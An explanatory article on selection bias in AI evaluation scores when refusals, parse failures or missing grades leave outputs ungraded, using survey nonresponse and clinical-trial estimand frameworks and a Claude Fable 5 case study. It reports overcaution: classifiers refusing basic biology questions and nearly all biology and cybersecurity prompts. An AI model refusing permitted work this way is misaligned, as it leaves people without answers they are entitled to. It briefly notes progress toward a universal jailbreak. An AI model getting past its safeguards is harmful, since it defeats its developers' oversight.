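# Selection bias when only some AI outputs can be graded

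## How ungraded outputs bias an evaluation score

An evaluation of an AI system grades the system's outputs on a set of prompts and reports a summary, usually an average such as the percentage of correct answers. This average requires a grade for every output, but some grades are often missing because the system declined the prompt, the scoring program could not read the reply, or nobody judged it. Evaluators commonly drop these cases and average the rest, which gives the complete-case mean.

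Dropping ungraded outputs does no harm if they would have scored about the same as the graded ones. If they would have scored worse, the reported score is too high, which is a form of selection bias. Adding more prompts doesn't correct it, because each new batch loses the same kind of output. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades because some people don't answer survey questions, and the terms and calculations these researchers use also apply to AI evaluation with a few adjustments.

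### From prompt to grade

Suppose a test set contains a chemistry question. The model, or a safety filter in front of it, may decline to answer, which is called a refusal. Some products send blocked requests to a fallback, a second and usually weaker model, so the question gets an answer, but from a different model. If the system does answer, a scoring program often has to extract the answer, such as a "yes", an option letter, or a number, from the text. If the program fails, the output is unparseable. A readable answer still needs a grade from a human annotator, the user who asked, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs). If none of them gives a usable grade, the label is missing.

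Any of these losses can be uneven. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models for bias by collecting 720 responses to prompts that varied a person's nationality and mental health. They then applied a typical refusal filter, which looks for phrases like "I cannot" and for very short replies. It removed 154 confirmed refusals, all from Llama 3.1. On one set of prompts, that model refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the other set, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, respectively. The filter therefore removed much of the unequal treatment that the audit was looking for. The filter was also fragile, because 20 of the refusals spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and a version that recognized only straight apostrophes let them through as ordinary answers. This lowered the apparent North Korean-to-American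 refusal ratio on the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

Unparseable outputs can also cluster. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a run of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts in a conversation sways a model's next verdict. The parser could not extract a yes or no from 7.09% of the 84,088 responses, and Temkit excluded those from the main analysis. Most came from two of the twelve models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote malformed answers or long conditional ones. The effect under study was about twice as large on items where the model was already uncertain. Conditional answers seem likely on such items, though this is a guess. If it is right, the exclusion removed some of the most informative cases.

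When labels are missing, the cause lies with the grader. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked twenty-five LLM judges to pick the more relevant of two passages. One judge, a Claude Sonnet model, declined 24.7% of the time and returned a malformed verdict another 22.4% of the time, even though the passages were intact. Nearly all the other judges never declined. A limited budget is a more common cause. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) treats an evaluation that can afford only limited human annotation as a missing-response problem from the start. Even more grades are missing when they come from users, since explicit feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026).

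### Unit and item nonresponse

Survey researchers call it unit nonresponse when a sampled person gives no interview, and item nonresponse when the person gives an interview but skips some questions. Both contribute to the bias of a survey estimate, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). Some AI evaluators have borrowed this language. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which measures how models respond to users' stated politics, warns that its complete-case estimates could be biased because non-response varies with the user biography in the prompt.

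A refusal corresponds to unit nonresponse because the evaluator sent a prompt and got no usable output. A missing label corresponds to item nonresponse because the output exists but lacks one or more scores. An unparseable output usually belongs with item nonresponse too, since a human reader could often find the answer that the program missed, but text so garbled or truncated that it contains no answer is closer to unit nonresponse. Item nonresponse can also affect whole files of scores. An audit in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found 112 refusal-score files missing for one harmfulness benchmark and 109 for each of two others, compared with three isolated missing scores among all the remaining metrics.

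The analogy between ungraded outputs and survey nonresponse is weakest for refusals. A person who hangs up on an interviewer still has an income, which the survey failed to record. But when a model refuses a chemistry question, it gives no answer that could be correct or incorrect. An answer with a missing label is much more like the survey case, because it is right or wrong and a grader could still find out which.

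Evaluators therefore have to decide how to count refusals, and their choices differ. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, parse failures and missing outputs as incorrect, so that no system can raise its accuracy by abstaining on hard items. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals and unparseable outputs. As a check, it repeats the analysis with each excluded output replaced by the most common response to that item. Both approaches make sense, because only the exam has wrong answers and the right treatment depends on what the score should describe.

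Grading refusals as if they were answers can make a score more misleading. When Kashif and colleagues passed all 154 refusals to their seven bias-scoring tools, a word-list tool called Bias-Lexicon rated nearly all of them clean. On the first set of prompts, its measured disparity between North Koreans and Americans fell from a ratio of 2.16 to 1.95, so the group that the model refused more often appeared better treated. They recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the content scores.

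### The bias identity

In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, 700 for routine prompts and 300 for science prompts. Every output contains an answer that someone could judge, so none are refusals. The existing grades are accurate, but 185 outputs have no usable grade.

| Prompt type | Outputs | Graded | Correct among graded | Ungraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 665 | 532 (80.0%) | 35 |
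| Science | 300 | 150 | 75 (50.0%) | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 815 | 607 (74.5%) | 185 |

The complete-case mean, which counts only the 815 graded outputs, is 607/815, or 74.5%. The true mean over all 1,000 outputs depends on how many of the 185 ungraded outputs are correct. If only 40% are, that adds 74 correct answers, and the true mean is 681/1,000, or 68.1%. The complete-case mean would then be 6.4 percentage points too high.

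The general rule takes two lines. Let *n* be the number of outputs and *m* the number without a grade. Write *G* for the mean of the graded outputs, *U* for the mean that the ungraded ones would have, and *T* for the true mean over all of them. The true mean is the average of *G* and *U*, each weighted by its share of the outputs:

*T* = (1 − *m*/*n*) × *G* + (*m*/*n*) × *U*

Subtracting this from *G* gives

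*G* − *T* = (*m*/*n*) × (*G* − *U*)

In words, the error of the complete-case mean equals the ungraded share times the gap between the graded and ungraded means. In the example that is 0.185 × (74.5 − 40.0) = 6.4 points, as before. The identity requires no assumption about why grades are missing, and it holds for any set of outputs whose grades exist, even if nobody has seen them.

Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive the same formula for surveys and illustrate it with quarterly spending on clothes. Respondents report a mean of $201. If 5% of the sample fails to respond and those people spend $501 on average, the respondent mean is $15.00 too low. If 40% fails to respond but those people spend $228 on average, the respondent mean is only $10.80 too low, so the survey with more nonresponse has the smaller error.

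The bias in an evaluation score depends on both the share of outputs that go ungraded and how much their accuracy differs from that of the graded ones. Suppose a benchmark loses 5% of its outputs, and the graded ones are 80% correct while the lost ones would have been 20% correct. Its score is 3 points too high, which is enough to reorder a close leaderboard. Suppose another benchmark loses 40% of its outputs, but these would have been exactly as accurate as the rest. Its score is unbiased, though noisier because it rests on fewer grades. A reader who saw only the completion rates, 95% and 60%, would trust the biased benchmark.

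The National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between survey nonresponse rates and measured bias. The share of ungraded outputs may be a similarly poor guide to bias in an evaluation score. A low share does limit the possible bias when scores run from 0 to 100%, which is the idea behind worst-case bounds. But it doesn't show how much graded and ungraded outputs differ in score, and the evaluator cannot observe that difference.

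### Why grades go missing

The size of the gap depends on the process that determines which outputs get graded. The standard classification of these processes goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examines when an analyst may ignore them. Rubin used the terms "missing at random" and "observed at random". Later writers settled on three categories, whose names are easy to mix up.

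Each output can be treated as having a response propensity, which is its probability of being graded. Groves and Couper describe this as a weighted coin flip for each member of a survey sample, rather than treating some people as permanent nonrespondents. The coin-flip model suits language models because a model that samples its replies may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

Grades are missing completely at random (MCAR) if an output's propensity to be graded depends on neither its recorded features nor its grade. This is the case, for example, when an evaluator can afford 200 human grades and picks 200 outputs at random. The complete-case mean then differs from the mean grade of all outputs only by chance.

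Grades are missing at random (MAR) if the propensity varies with recorded features but, with those features held fixed, does not depend on the grade. Suppose science answers need expert graders, who are scarce, so the evaluator sends them a random half of those answers. Science answers then go ungraded far more often than routine ones, but right and wrong science answers are equally likely to be graded. In the "selective labels" problem, outcomes are known only for cases that some earlier decision selected. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) classifies this problem as MAR if the decision used only features the analyst can also see. The complete-case mean is generally biased under MAR, but the recorded features contain the information needed to correct it.

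Grades are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that an output is graded depends on its unseen grade, even among outputs with identical recorded features. This can happen with user feedback, for example, because dissatisfied users are more likely to leave it. If a chatbot satisfies 90% of its users, and 10% of the unhappy users and 2% of the happy ones leave a rating, then 1,000 conversations produce 10 bad ratings and 18 good ones. The measured satisfaction rate is 64%, well below the true 90%. Selection makes the system look worse in this case, but it can also make a system look better.

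The National Research Council gives survey examples that show why the distinction matters. In a 2005 education survey, women responded at higher rates than men, which could have biased the results on adult education, but adjusting for sex resolved the problem. In surveys of volunteering, the conventional adjustments leave the bias in place because people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, even within demographic groups.

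### Why the graded data cannot settle it

An evaluator can sometimes rule out that grades are missing completely at random (MCAR). In the invented example, 95% of routine outputs have a grade but only 50% of science outputs do. This difference is far too large to be due to chance if the graded outputs were chosen at random from all 1,000. The comparison requires only the prompt type, which is recorded for every output.

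The evaluator's data cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR. That would require knowing whether correct and incorrect science answers were equally likely to be graded, which depends on how many of the 150 ungraded science answers are correct. If 75 are, then 75 of 150 correct answers (50%) and 75 of 150 incorrect ones (50%) were graded, which is MAR. If only 50 are, then 75 of 125 correct answers (60%) and 75 of 175 incorrect ones (43%) were graded, which is MNAR. In both cases, the evaluator's file contains the same 150 graded science answers, 75 of them correct, and 150 blanks.

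More data of the same kind would not show how accurate the ungraded outputs are, because it would only measure the graded accuracy and the share of blanks more precisely. If the ungraded outputs of each type are as accurate as the graded ones of that type, 103 of the 185 are correct and the true score is 71.0%, but if only 74 are correct, it is 68.1%. In the second case, the error is 6.4 points. Of these, 3.5 points come from having too few science answers among the graded outputs, which can be seen in the table. The other 2.9 points come from ungraded answers being worse than graded answers of the same type, and this part cannot be calculated from the 815 grades.

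This is why an argument for MAR has to rest on knowledge of how the grading worked. Records showing that outputs were chosen for grading at random within each prompt type would justify the assumption. Convenience doesn't justify it, though it is easy to assume MAR without noticing. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* starts from the fact that dissatisfied users leave more feedback, then assumes that within any one topic, getting feedback is unrelated to quality. This would hold if users were unhappy mainly because of the topics they asked about, but not if, among users asking about the same topic, those who got bad answers were still more likely to complain.

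Occasionally, complete data are available and the bias can be measured directly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studies a measure of whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer. The measure was 0.507 on the full population and about 7 points higher on correctly answered cases alone. Reweighting those cases by the number of reasoning steps, a recorded feature that predicts which cases get selected, lowered the estimate only to 0.564. Some of the remaining 5.7 points may be due to chance, since the effective sample size after reweighting was only 472, or to a poorly fitting model of selection, since a more flexible version lowered the estimate to 0.555. Still, if step count had captured everything that linked selection to the measure, the estimate should have been much closer to 0.507.

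## Deciding what the score should describe

Whether a refusal counts as missing data depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often people who ask a model chemistry questions get a correct answer. A refusal isn't a correct answer, so that prompt scores zero and nothing is missing. If the evaluator instead wants to measure the model's chemistry knowledge, the same refusal leaves the score for that prompt unknown. The ungraded share in the bias identity, *m*/*n*, can therefore be zero for one measurement and large for another with the same outputs.

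The evaluator therefore needs to choose the estimand, the exact quantity the score should estimate, before counting what is missing. In the invented example, the estimand is the percentage of all 1,000 outputs that are correct. The example contains no refusals, so the 185 ungraded outputs are missing data whichever question the evaluator asks.

### Intercurrent events in clinical trials

Clinical trials have a similar problem, because patients stop taking the drug, add a second one, or die before anyone can measure the outcome. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of a drug-regulation guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), calls these intercurrent events, which it defines as events after the start of treatment that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist.

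FDA treats intercurrent events separately from missing data. If a cancer patient switches to another treatment, the switch is an intercurrent event, and researchers have to decide whether the outcome after it counts as part of defining the trial's question. If the trial ends before a patient's outcome has occurred, the outcome is missing, and researchers have to account for that in the statistical analysis.

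Refusals and fallbacks resemble intercurrent events because the system would also produce them in real use. Missing labels are missing data because they result from how the evaluator did the grading. Unparseable outputs are usually missing data too, but if a customer's software has to read the output, a malformed answer is also a failure in real use.

The rule for such events is only one part of an estimand. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists five parts: population, treatments, endpoint, summary measure, and intercurrent events with the strategies for them. In an AI evaluation, these would be the prompts, the system and its settings, the score for one output, the average, and the rule for refusals. If the score should describe real use, the prompts must represent the deployment distribution, which is all the prompts and outputs that occur in real use,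 in their real proportions.

### Five rules for refusals

An evaluator can handle refusals in at least five ways. Four of them have a rough counterpart among the strategies in E9(R1).

| Rule | Question it answers | Closest strategy in E9(R1) |
|---|---|---|
| Count a refusal as a failure | How often does a user get a correct answer from this model? | Composite |
| Count the fallback's answer | How often does a user get a correct answer from the whole product? | Treatment policy |
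| Estimate the score the model would have had if it had answered | How capable is the model when no safeguard intervenes? | Hypothetical |
| Average over answered prompts only | When the model does answer, how often is it right? | Principal stratum or while on treatment |
| Leave the result unreported | Can this test produce a trustworthy score on acceptable terms? | None |

Under a composite strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome, so a patient who stops a drug because of its side effects counts as a treatment failure. A treatment policy strategy uses the patient's outcome whether or not the event happened, so any extra medication the patient took becomes part of the treatment under study. Under a hypothetical strategy, the outcome of interest is the one the patient would have had without the event, for example if the extra medication had not been available.

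A principal stratum strategy restricts the question either to patients who would experience the event or to those who would not, such as those able to tolerate the drug. A while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the event, such as a patient's symptoms before death. This strategy fits an AI agent that works for an hour before a safeguard stops it, but not a refused exam question, because there is no earlier work to judge.

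Evaluations differ from trials in at least two ways. A trial estimates an effect, which is the difference between outcomes under two treatments, while an evaluation score usually describes one system. Also, a patient can't both take and not take the extra medication, so researchers always have to infer the hypothetical outcome. A developer can sometimes measure the hypothetical score directly by giving a model the same prompt with and without a safety filter.

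Refusing can also be the right response, as when a prompt asks for help with a bioweapon, so counting refusals as failures makes sense only for prompts that deserve an answer. And a developer can change how readily a filter blocks requests, even after the evaluation, whereas a drug company can't adjust the side effects its patients have.

The match is loosest for the average over answered prompts. The FDA distinguishes patients who would tolerate a particular drug if they received it from patients who did tolerate whichever drug they got, because different patients may tolerate each drug. The prompts a model answered are like the patients who did tolerate their drug, so this average can mislead when two models answer different prompts.

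### The evaluations of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, several evaluators had to choose a rule for the same model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. Anthropic says they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). In Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, most evaluators used the API, the interface for developers, where a blocked request produces a refusal unless the customer turns on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

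Scoring rules can give very different results for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, because its classifiers blocked every prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would therefore score 0% if refusals count as failures, about 79% to 88% if answers from its fallback, Opus 4.8, count, and about 84% to 93% if the score estimates how it would have done unblocked, based on Mythos. An average over answered prompts would be undefined, since there were none.

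Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, counted the fallback's answers when it scored Fable 5. Fable 5 took first place on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. Opus 4.8 answered instead on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average in real use. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a session can contain many requests, but the benchmarks probably contain more advanced science than ordinary use does. If so, the 64.9 describes the product on a harder and more heavily filtered mix of prompts than most customers send.

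Readers also can't work out the other scores from a blended one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. Opus 4.8 could have got anywhere from none to all of those right, so Fable 5's score with refusals counted as failures could be anywhere from 44% to 53%.

*Claude Fable 5* (2026), by Vals AI, another benchmarking company, reports scores with the fallback on. The company chose this setting because the API refused so many requests, especially about biology and cybersecurity. It also published scores that count every refusal as a failure, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows the two sets side by side. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

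If the 93.18% and 55.56% scores come from the same run, the 37.6-point gap between them is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Opus 4.8 therefore gave about 40% of the correct answers counted in the 93.18%. Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% of the questions and got 55.56% of the total right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%. Someone who saw only the 55.56% might think Fable 5 is bad at science, when most of the shortfall came from refusals.

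### Why the overall index barely moved

The GPQA Diamond score fell by 37.6 points, but Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, mainly because the index doesn't include GPQA Diamond. The update log in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) shows that the index covered only finance and coding in June. Vals AI's *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026) describes a related index from the same period, which gives finance a weight of 2.0 and coding 1.4.

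Vals AI named four benchmarks that the fallback mainly affected: Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU. Only Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, counted toward the index. It made up a quarter of the coding score, so its weight in the index was 1.4 × 0.25 / 3.4, or about 10%. If the index's whole drop of 0.22 points came from Terminal-Bench, the score on that benchmark fell by only about 2 points.

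Averaging would have hidden much of the problem even if the index had included GPQA Diamond. If that benchmark had a weight of 10%, a fall of 37.6 points on it would lower the index by less than 4 points, which looks like an ordinary difference between two models. The index is still a reasonable guide for someone buying a model for finance or coding work, where refusals lowered Fable 5's scores only slightly, but not for a biologist, because Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

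### ARC Prize's decision not to test

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because of data retention, not refusals. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic to the model. The foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, because the tests only work if models haven't seen the questions. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

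In this case every grade was missing, so no rule for refusals could have produced a score. The trial guideline has no strategy for this situation, since all of its strategies define something to estimate. Its closest advice is to consider a different estimand, trial design or method of analysis when a reliable estimate isn't possible.

### The case for and against each rule

Counting refusals as failures, as *JMed48k* does, stops a model from gaining by abstaining. The score also describes what an API user gets with the fallback off. But it mixes what the model can do with what its developer allows. It also treats a refusal as no better than a wrong answer, although a wrong answer may do more harm to someone who believes it. An evaluator could avoid this second problem by scoring refusals between correct and incorrect answers, and the FDA allows composite outcomes of this kind.

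Some evaluators count refusals as failures without having chosen to. According to *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, the software by default passes a refusal on to scoring, where it typically gets a zero that looks the same as a genuine failure.

Counting the fallback's answers suits people who will use the product with the fallback on. It also needs no assumptions about unseen answers, because graders can grade what the fallback wrote. But one model then gets credit on a leaderboard for another's answers. Counting them also makes the two models look more alike than they are, since both scores include Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked prompts. The FDA describes the same effect in trials meant to show that one drug is no worse than another. If patients in both groups move to other medication, their outcomes can become more similar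 for reasons unrelated to the original drugs. The FDA suggests also reporting how many patients used additional medication. Artificial Analysis did the equivalent by publishing the fallback rate.

Risk assessment needs the score the model would have had if it had answered, because a developer can't tell how strong its safeguards need to be without knowing what the model could do if they failed. They might fail. Anthropic reports that UK AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the safeguards, within a brief initial testing window. Users of Mythos 5 already have the model with some of the safeguards lifted. The score is harder to defend to a customer deciding whether to pay for the model because, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects, a score without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use.

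Risk assessors also need scores with the safeguards on. Anthropic ran cyberattack tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked responses instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress on the tasks. This is evidence that the classifiers work when nobody is trying to evade them, but not that the model lacks the skill. Such results can also go out of date, because the developer can retune the classifiers. After Anthropic changed the safeguard on frontier AI development to trigger a fallback to an Opus model, it revised Fable 5's system card, its technical and safety report on the model.

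The phrase "if the model had answered" is also ambiguous. FDA points out a similar ambiguity in "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that none was available or that the patient didn't need any. For Fable 5, the scenario can be the same model with the classifiers switched off, and Mythos 5 comes close to that. If a model learned to refuse during training, there is nothing to switch off, so the evaluator would have to reword the prompt or retrain the model, and a retrained model might differ in other ways. Outside evaluators often can't switch off the classifiers or retrain the model, so they depend on the developer's figures or on estimates that need further assumptions.

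An average over answered prompts helps someone who already has an answer decide how far to trust it. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed without Opus 4.8. As a general measure of quality, though, this average is easy to inflate, since a model that answered one question in a hundred and got it right would score 100%. The average should therefore be reported with the share of prompts answered.

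Leaving the result unreported can protect a test, since leaked questions could inflate the scores of every later model. It also avoids publishing a number that most readers would misunderstand. But it creates another selection problem, because a leaderboard that leaves out models whose terms prevent testing shows the state of the art only among the remaining models. This gap may be temporary. Anthropic's *Covered models* describes a later offer of zero data retention to eligible customers, and ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* lists scores for a later version, Fable 5.2, from November 2026.

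### Choosing by the decision at stake

The FDA recommends starting with the trial's objective, using it to define the estimand (the quantity to be estimated), and only then choosing the data and the method of analysis. For an AI evaluation, this means asking who will act on the score and what happens to that person when the model refuses.

A company that plans to use the API without a fallback should count refusals as failures, preferably on prompts like its own. If it plans to use the fallback, it should count the fallback's answers and also check the fallback rate. A team deciding whether its staff need to check each answer needs the accuracy on answered prompts. A developer or government deciding how strong the safeguards must be needs the model's score without them. Judging whether the existing safeguards are good enough requires separate tests, with the safeguards on and people trying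 to get past them. A test owner who can't run the model without exposing private questions should publish no score and explain why.

Readers of a public leaderboard face several of these decisions, so it should usually publish more than one score. This takes little extra work when the scores come from the same run and the evaluator knows which model produced each answer. By September 2026, Vals AI's launch note *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave scores under both of the company's rules.

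The evaluator should also choose the rules before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever rules give the ranking they prefer. Vals AI turned on the fallback after it saw how often the API refused, which was a reasonable response to an unfamiliar product. Publishing both scores, as Vals AI did, makes it much harder to favor a ranking this way.

When an evaluator can't measure the quantity that the decision requires, the FDA suggests a treatment policy estimate may still be useful. It recommends also reporting the more relevant estimate, along with that estimate's limitations. An outside evaluator with only ordinary API access who wants to know how much biology Fable 5 knows can publish the blended score and the fallback rate. But if the classifiers block nearly every question on a benchmark, the blended score mostly measures Opus 4.8.

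## Recording what happened to every output and reporting response rates

An evaluator can apply a rule for refusals or missing grades only if the log records what happened to each prompt. If a score file uses 1 for correct answers, 0 for incorrect ones and a blank for everything else, nobody can later tell whether a blank was a refusal, a server error, an answer the judge failed to grade or an answer that never reached the judge.

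Survey researchers had the same problem with interviews. Since 1998, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has published standard codes for the outcome of each sampled case. Its committees reviewed more than two dozen earlier schemes and found no two exactly alike, according to AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023). The schemes had between seven and 28 basic categories, so two surveys could report response rates that meant different things. AAPOR has since adapted the codes for establishments in *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), and AI outputs need a similar adaptation.

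### A set of codes for AI outputs

AAPOR sorts cases into completed interviews, eligible cases without an interview, cases of unknown eligibility, and ineligible cases. Every case gets exactly one final code.

In the invented example, suppose the 1,000 outputs came from a run of 1,100 prompts, and the model wrote no complete answer of its own to the other 100. Suppose also that the evaluator wanted to score each answer for clarity as well as correctness, and that 65 of the 815 outputs with a correctness grade have no clarity score.

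| Code | What happened | Closest AAPOR outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Answered, all scores present | Complete interview | 750 |
| A2 | Answered, correctness grade only | Partial interview | 65 |
| A3 | Answered by a fallback and graded | Interview by proxy | 30 |
| B1 | Refused by the model | Refusal by the sampled person | 25 |
| B2 | Blocked by a filter, with no fallback answer | Refusal by someone else in the household | 20 |
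| B3 | Cut off at the token limit before the answer | Break-off | 10 |
| B4 | Tool or server error | Technical problem | 15 |
| C1 | Unparseable | Inadequate audio quality | 30 |
| C2 | Judge failed | None | 20 |
| C3 | Grader skipped it | None | 15 |
| C4 | Never sent for grading | Not attempted | 120 |

The token limit in B3 is the maximum length of a reply, counted in word fragments called tokens. The counts for the four C codes add up to the example's 185 ungraded outputs.

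B1 and B2 need separate codes because a developer can retune a filter without changing the model. AAPOR makes a similar distinction between a person who declines an interview and a parent who won't let a child take part. Its closest match to a fallback is a proxy, someone who answers for the sampled person. AAPOR requires researchers to mark proxy interviews in the data file. When researchers replace a sampled case with another, AAPOR recommends calculating response rates with and without the replacements, which is also good advice for fallbacks.

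C2 and C3 have no real counterpart in surveys, because a survey answer is usable once the respondent gives it, whereas an AI output still needs somebody to judge it.

AAPOR also lets researchers who release a survey sample in batches leave out a batch if they never tried to contact anyone in it. After the first contact attempt, they must account for every case in the batch, including those they never attempted. An evaluator who stops a run halfway to save money should likewise account for the prompts that the run never reached. If the hardest questions come last in the test set, leaving them out would raise the score.

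Under AAPOR's rules, a refusal stays a refusal unless the person later gives an interview or turns out to be ineligible, so unanswered calls afterwards don't change the code. Likewise, if a model refuses and then times out on a retry, the evaluator should record a refusal. But if the model refuses twice and answers on the third attempt, an evaluator following AAPOR's rules would record only the answer. That works for surveys, where researchers want the person's opinion however many calls it takes, but not for evaluating a product whose customers ask once. The evaluator should record every attempt and score the first, unless the product itself retries.

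Some logs also contain entries such as "retries exhausted". AAPOR warns against codes like this because they describe where a case stands in the process rather than what happened on the last attempt.

### Calculating the response rate

AAPOR's minimum response rate, RR1, is the number of complete interviews divided by every case that was or might have been eligible:

RR1 = *I* / [(*I* + *P*) + (*R* + *NC* + *O*) + *U*]

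*I* is the number of complete interviews, *P* partial ones, *R* refusals and break-offs, *NC* people the survey never reached, *O* other eligible cases without an interview, and *U* cases of unknown eligibility. In the example, *I* is 750 and the denominator is all 1,100 prompts, so RR1 is 68.2%. This calculation treats the 30 fallback answers as nonresponse by the model under test. Counting them as complete raises the rate to 780/1,100, or 70.9%.

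RR2 adds partial interviews to the numerator, which gives 815/1,100, or 74.1%. The gap between RR1 and RR2 depends on what the evaluator counts as complete. AAPOR gives several thresholds, such as answering more than 80% of all questions or 100% of the crucial ones, and asks researchers to choose one before they collect data. If the evaluator needed only the correctness grade, all 815 outputs would be complete and both rates would be 74.1%.

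The remaining rates differ in how they treat cases of unknown eligibility. A fixed test set has no such cases because the evaluator chose every prompt, but live traffic can. Suppose the 1,100 prompts came from real users and the evaluator wanted only questions with a checkable answer. Nobody has read the 120 unsent conversations, so the number that qualify is unknown. If someone reads 40 of them at random and 24 qualify, the estimated eligible share, which AAPOR calls *e*, is 60%.

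| Unsent conversations counted as eligible | Complete only | Complete and partial |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 | RR1: 68.2% | RR2: 74.1% |
| An estimated 60% (72) | RR3: 71.3% | RR4: 77.5% |
| None | RR5: 76.5% | RR6: 83.2% |

One log therefore yields six response rates that span 15 points. This is why AAPOR requires researchers to name the rate they report instead of writing "the response rate is X." They must also explain how they estimated *e*, and they may not choose a value to boost the result. They may use RR5 and RR6 only if every case's eligibility is known or there is good reason to think that none of the unknown cases is eligible.

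A single rate also doesn't show where the losses happened. AAPOR asks researchers to report the rate for each stage of a multi-stage survey as well as the overall rate. In the example, the model completed its own answer to 1,000 of 1,100 prompts (90.9%), and 815 of those 1,000 answers have a correctness grade (81.5%). The product of these two rates is RR2, 74.1%. Most of the loss came from grading, so hiring more graders would help more than rewording the prompts that the model refused.

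### How refusals and fallbacks drop out of the record

The accuracy of these codes depends on the signals used to assign them, and a refusal does not always look like a failure. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists three forms. When a safety classifier intervenes, the API returns a reply with the stop reason "refusal". When a request fails input or copyright checks, the API returns an error. When the model itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text, so the evaluator has to recognize it from the wording, and a phrase filter can miss it because it contains a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one.

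A classifier refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so software that monitors only errors will miss it. In a batch job, Anthropic labels the refused request "succeeded".

Checking for blank replies doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that a model sometimes returns an empty reply with the normal stop reason, typically after using a tool, so a blank may be a B1, a B2 or neither. A reply that contains text may also be a refusal. The sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation includes text written before the classifier intervened. With Anthropic's managed agents, a refused turn can have the normal stop reason, so the evaluator also has to check a second field. Cut-off replies are easier to identify, because the API has separate stop reasons for reaching the token limit and for filling the context window, the most text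 the model can handle at once.

*Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026), a blog post by the company Caura.ai, describes a recording failure in PeerRank, the company's benchmark in which models grade each other's answers. The log listed all 110 calls to Claude Fable 5 as successful. Caura.ai then re-ran the suspicious questions and saved the stop reason, which its software had been discarding. Four of the responses were refusals with no text, all to basic biology questions such as the difference between DNA and RNA.

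In a later run of 200 questions, the software did count the blanks, including six for Fable 5. But it still passed them to the judges, who gave them about 1 out of 10, and it kept those scores in the average. Fable 5 came third with 8.35, behind Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.48. If each question has equal weight, removing six scores of 1 would raise Fable 5's average to about 8.58 and put it first. That average would cover only answered prompts, and Caura.ai had not confirmed that all six blanks were refusals. With the stop reasons stored, a reader could calculate both averages.

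A fallback can keep a refusal from being seen, which is why Anthropic's documentation recommends it. If the software records the switch to another model in a separate event log, and the score file lists only the model that the evaluator requested, the fallback's answers will count as that model's own. The score file therefore needs one column for the model requested and another for the model that answered. The same setup can affect models differently. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, has no server-side fallback, so its blocked prompts would appear as refusals beside other models' fallback answers unless the evaluator built the retry separately.

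### What default settings do to the score

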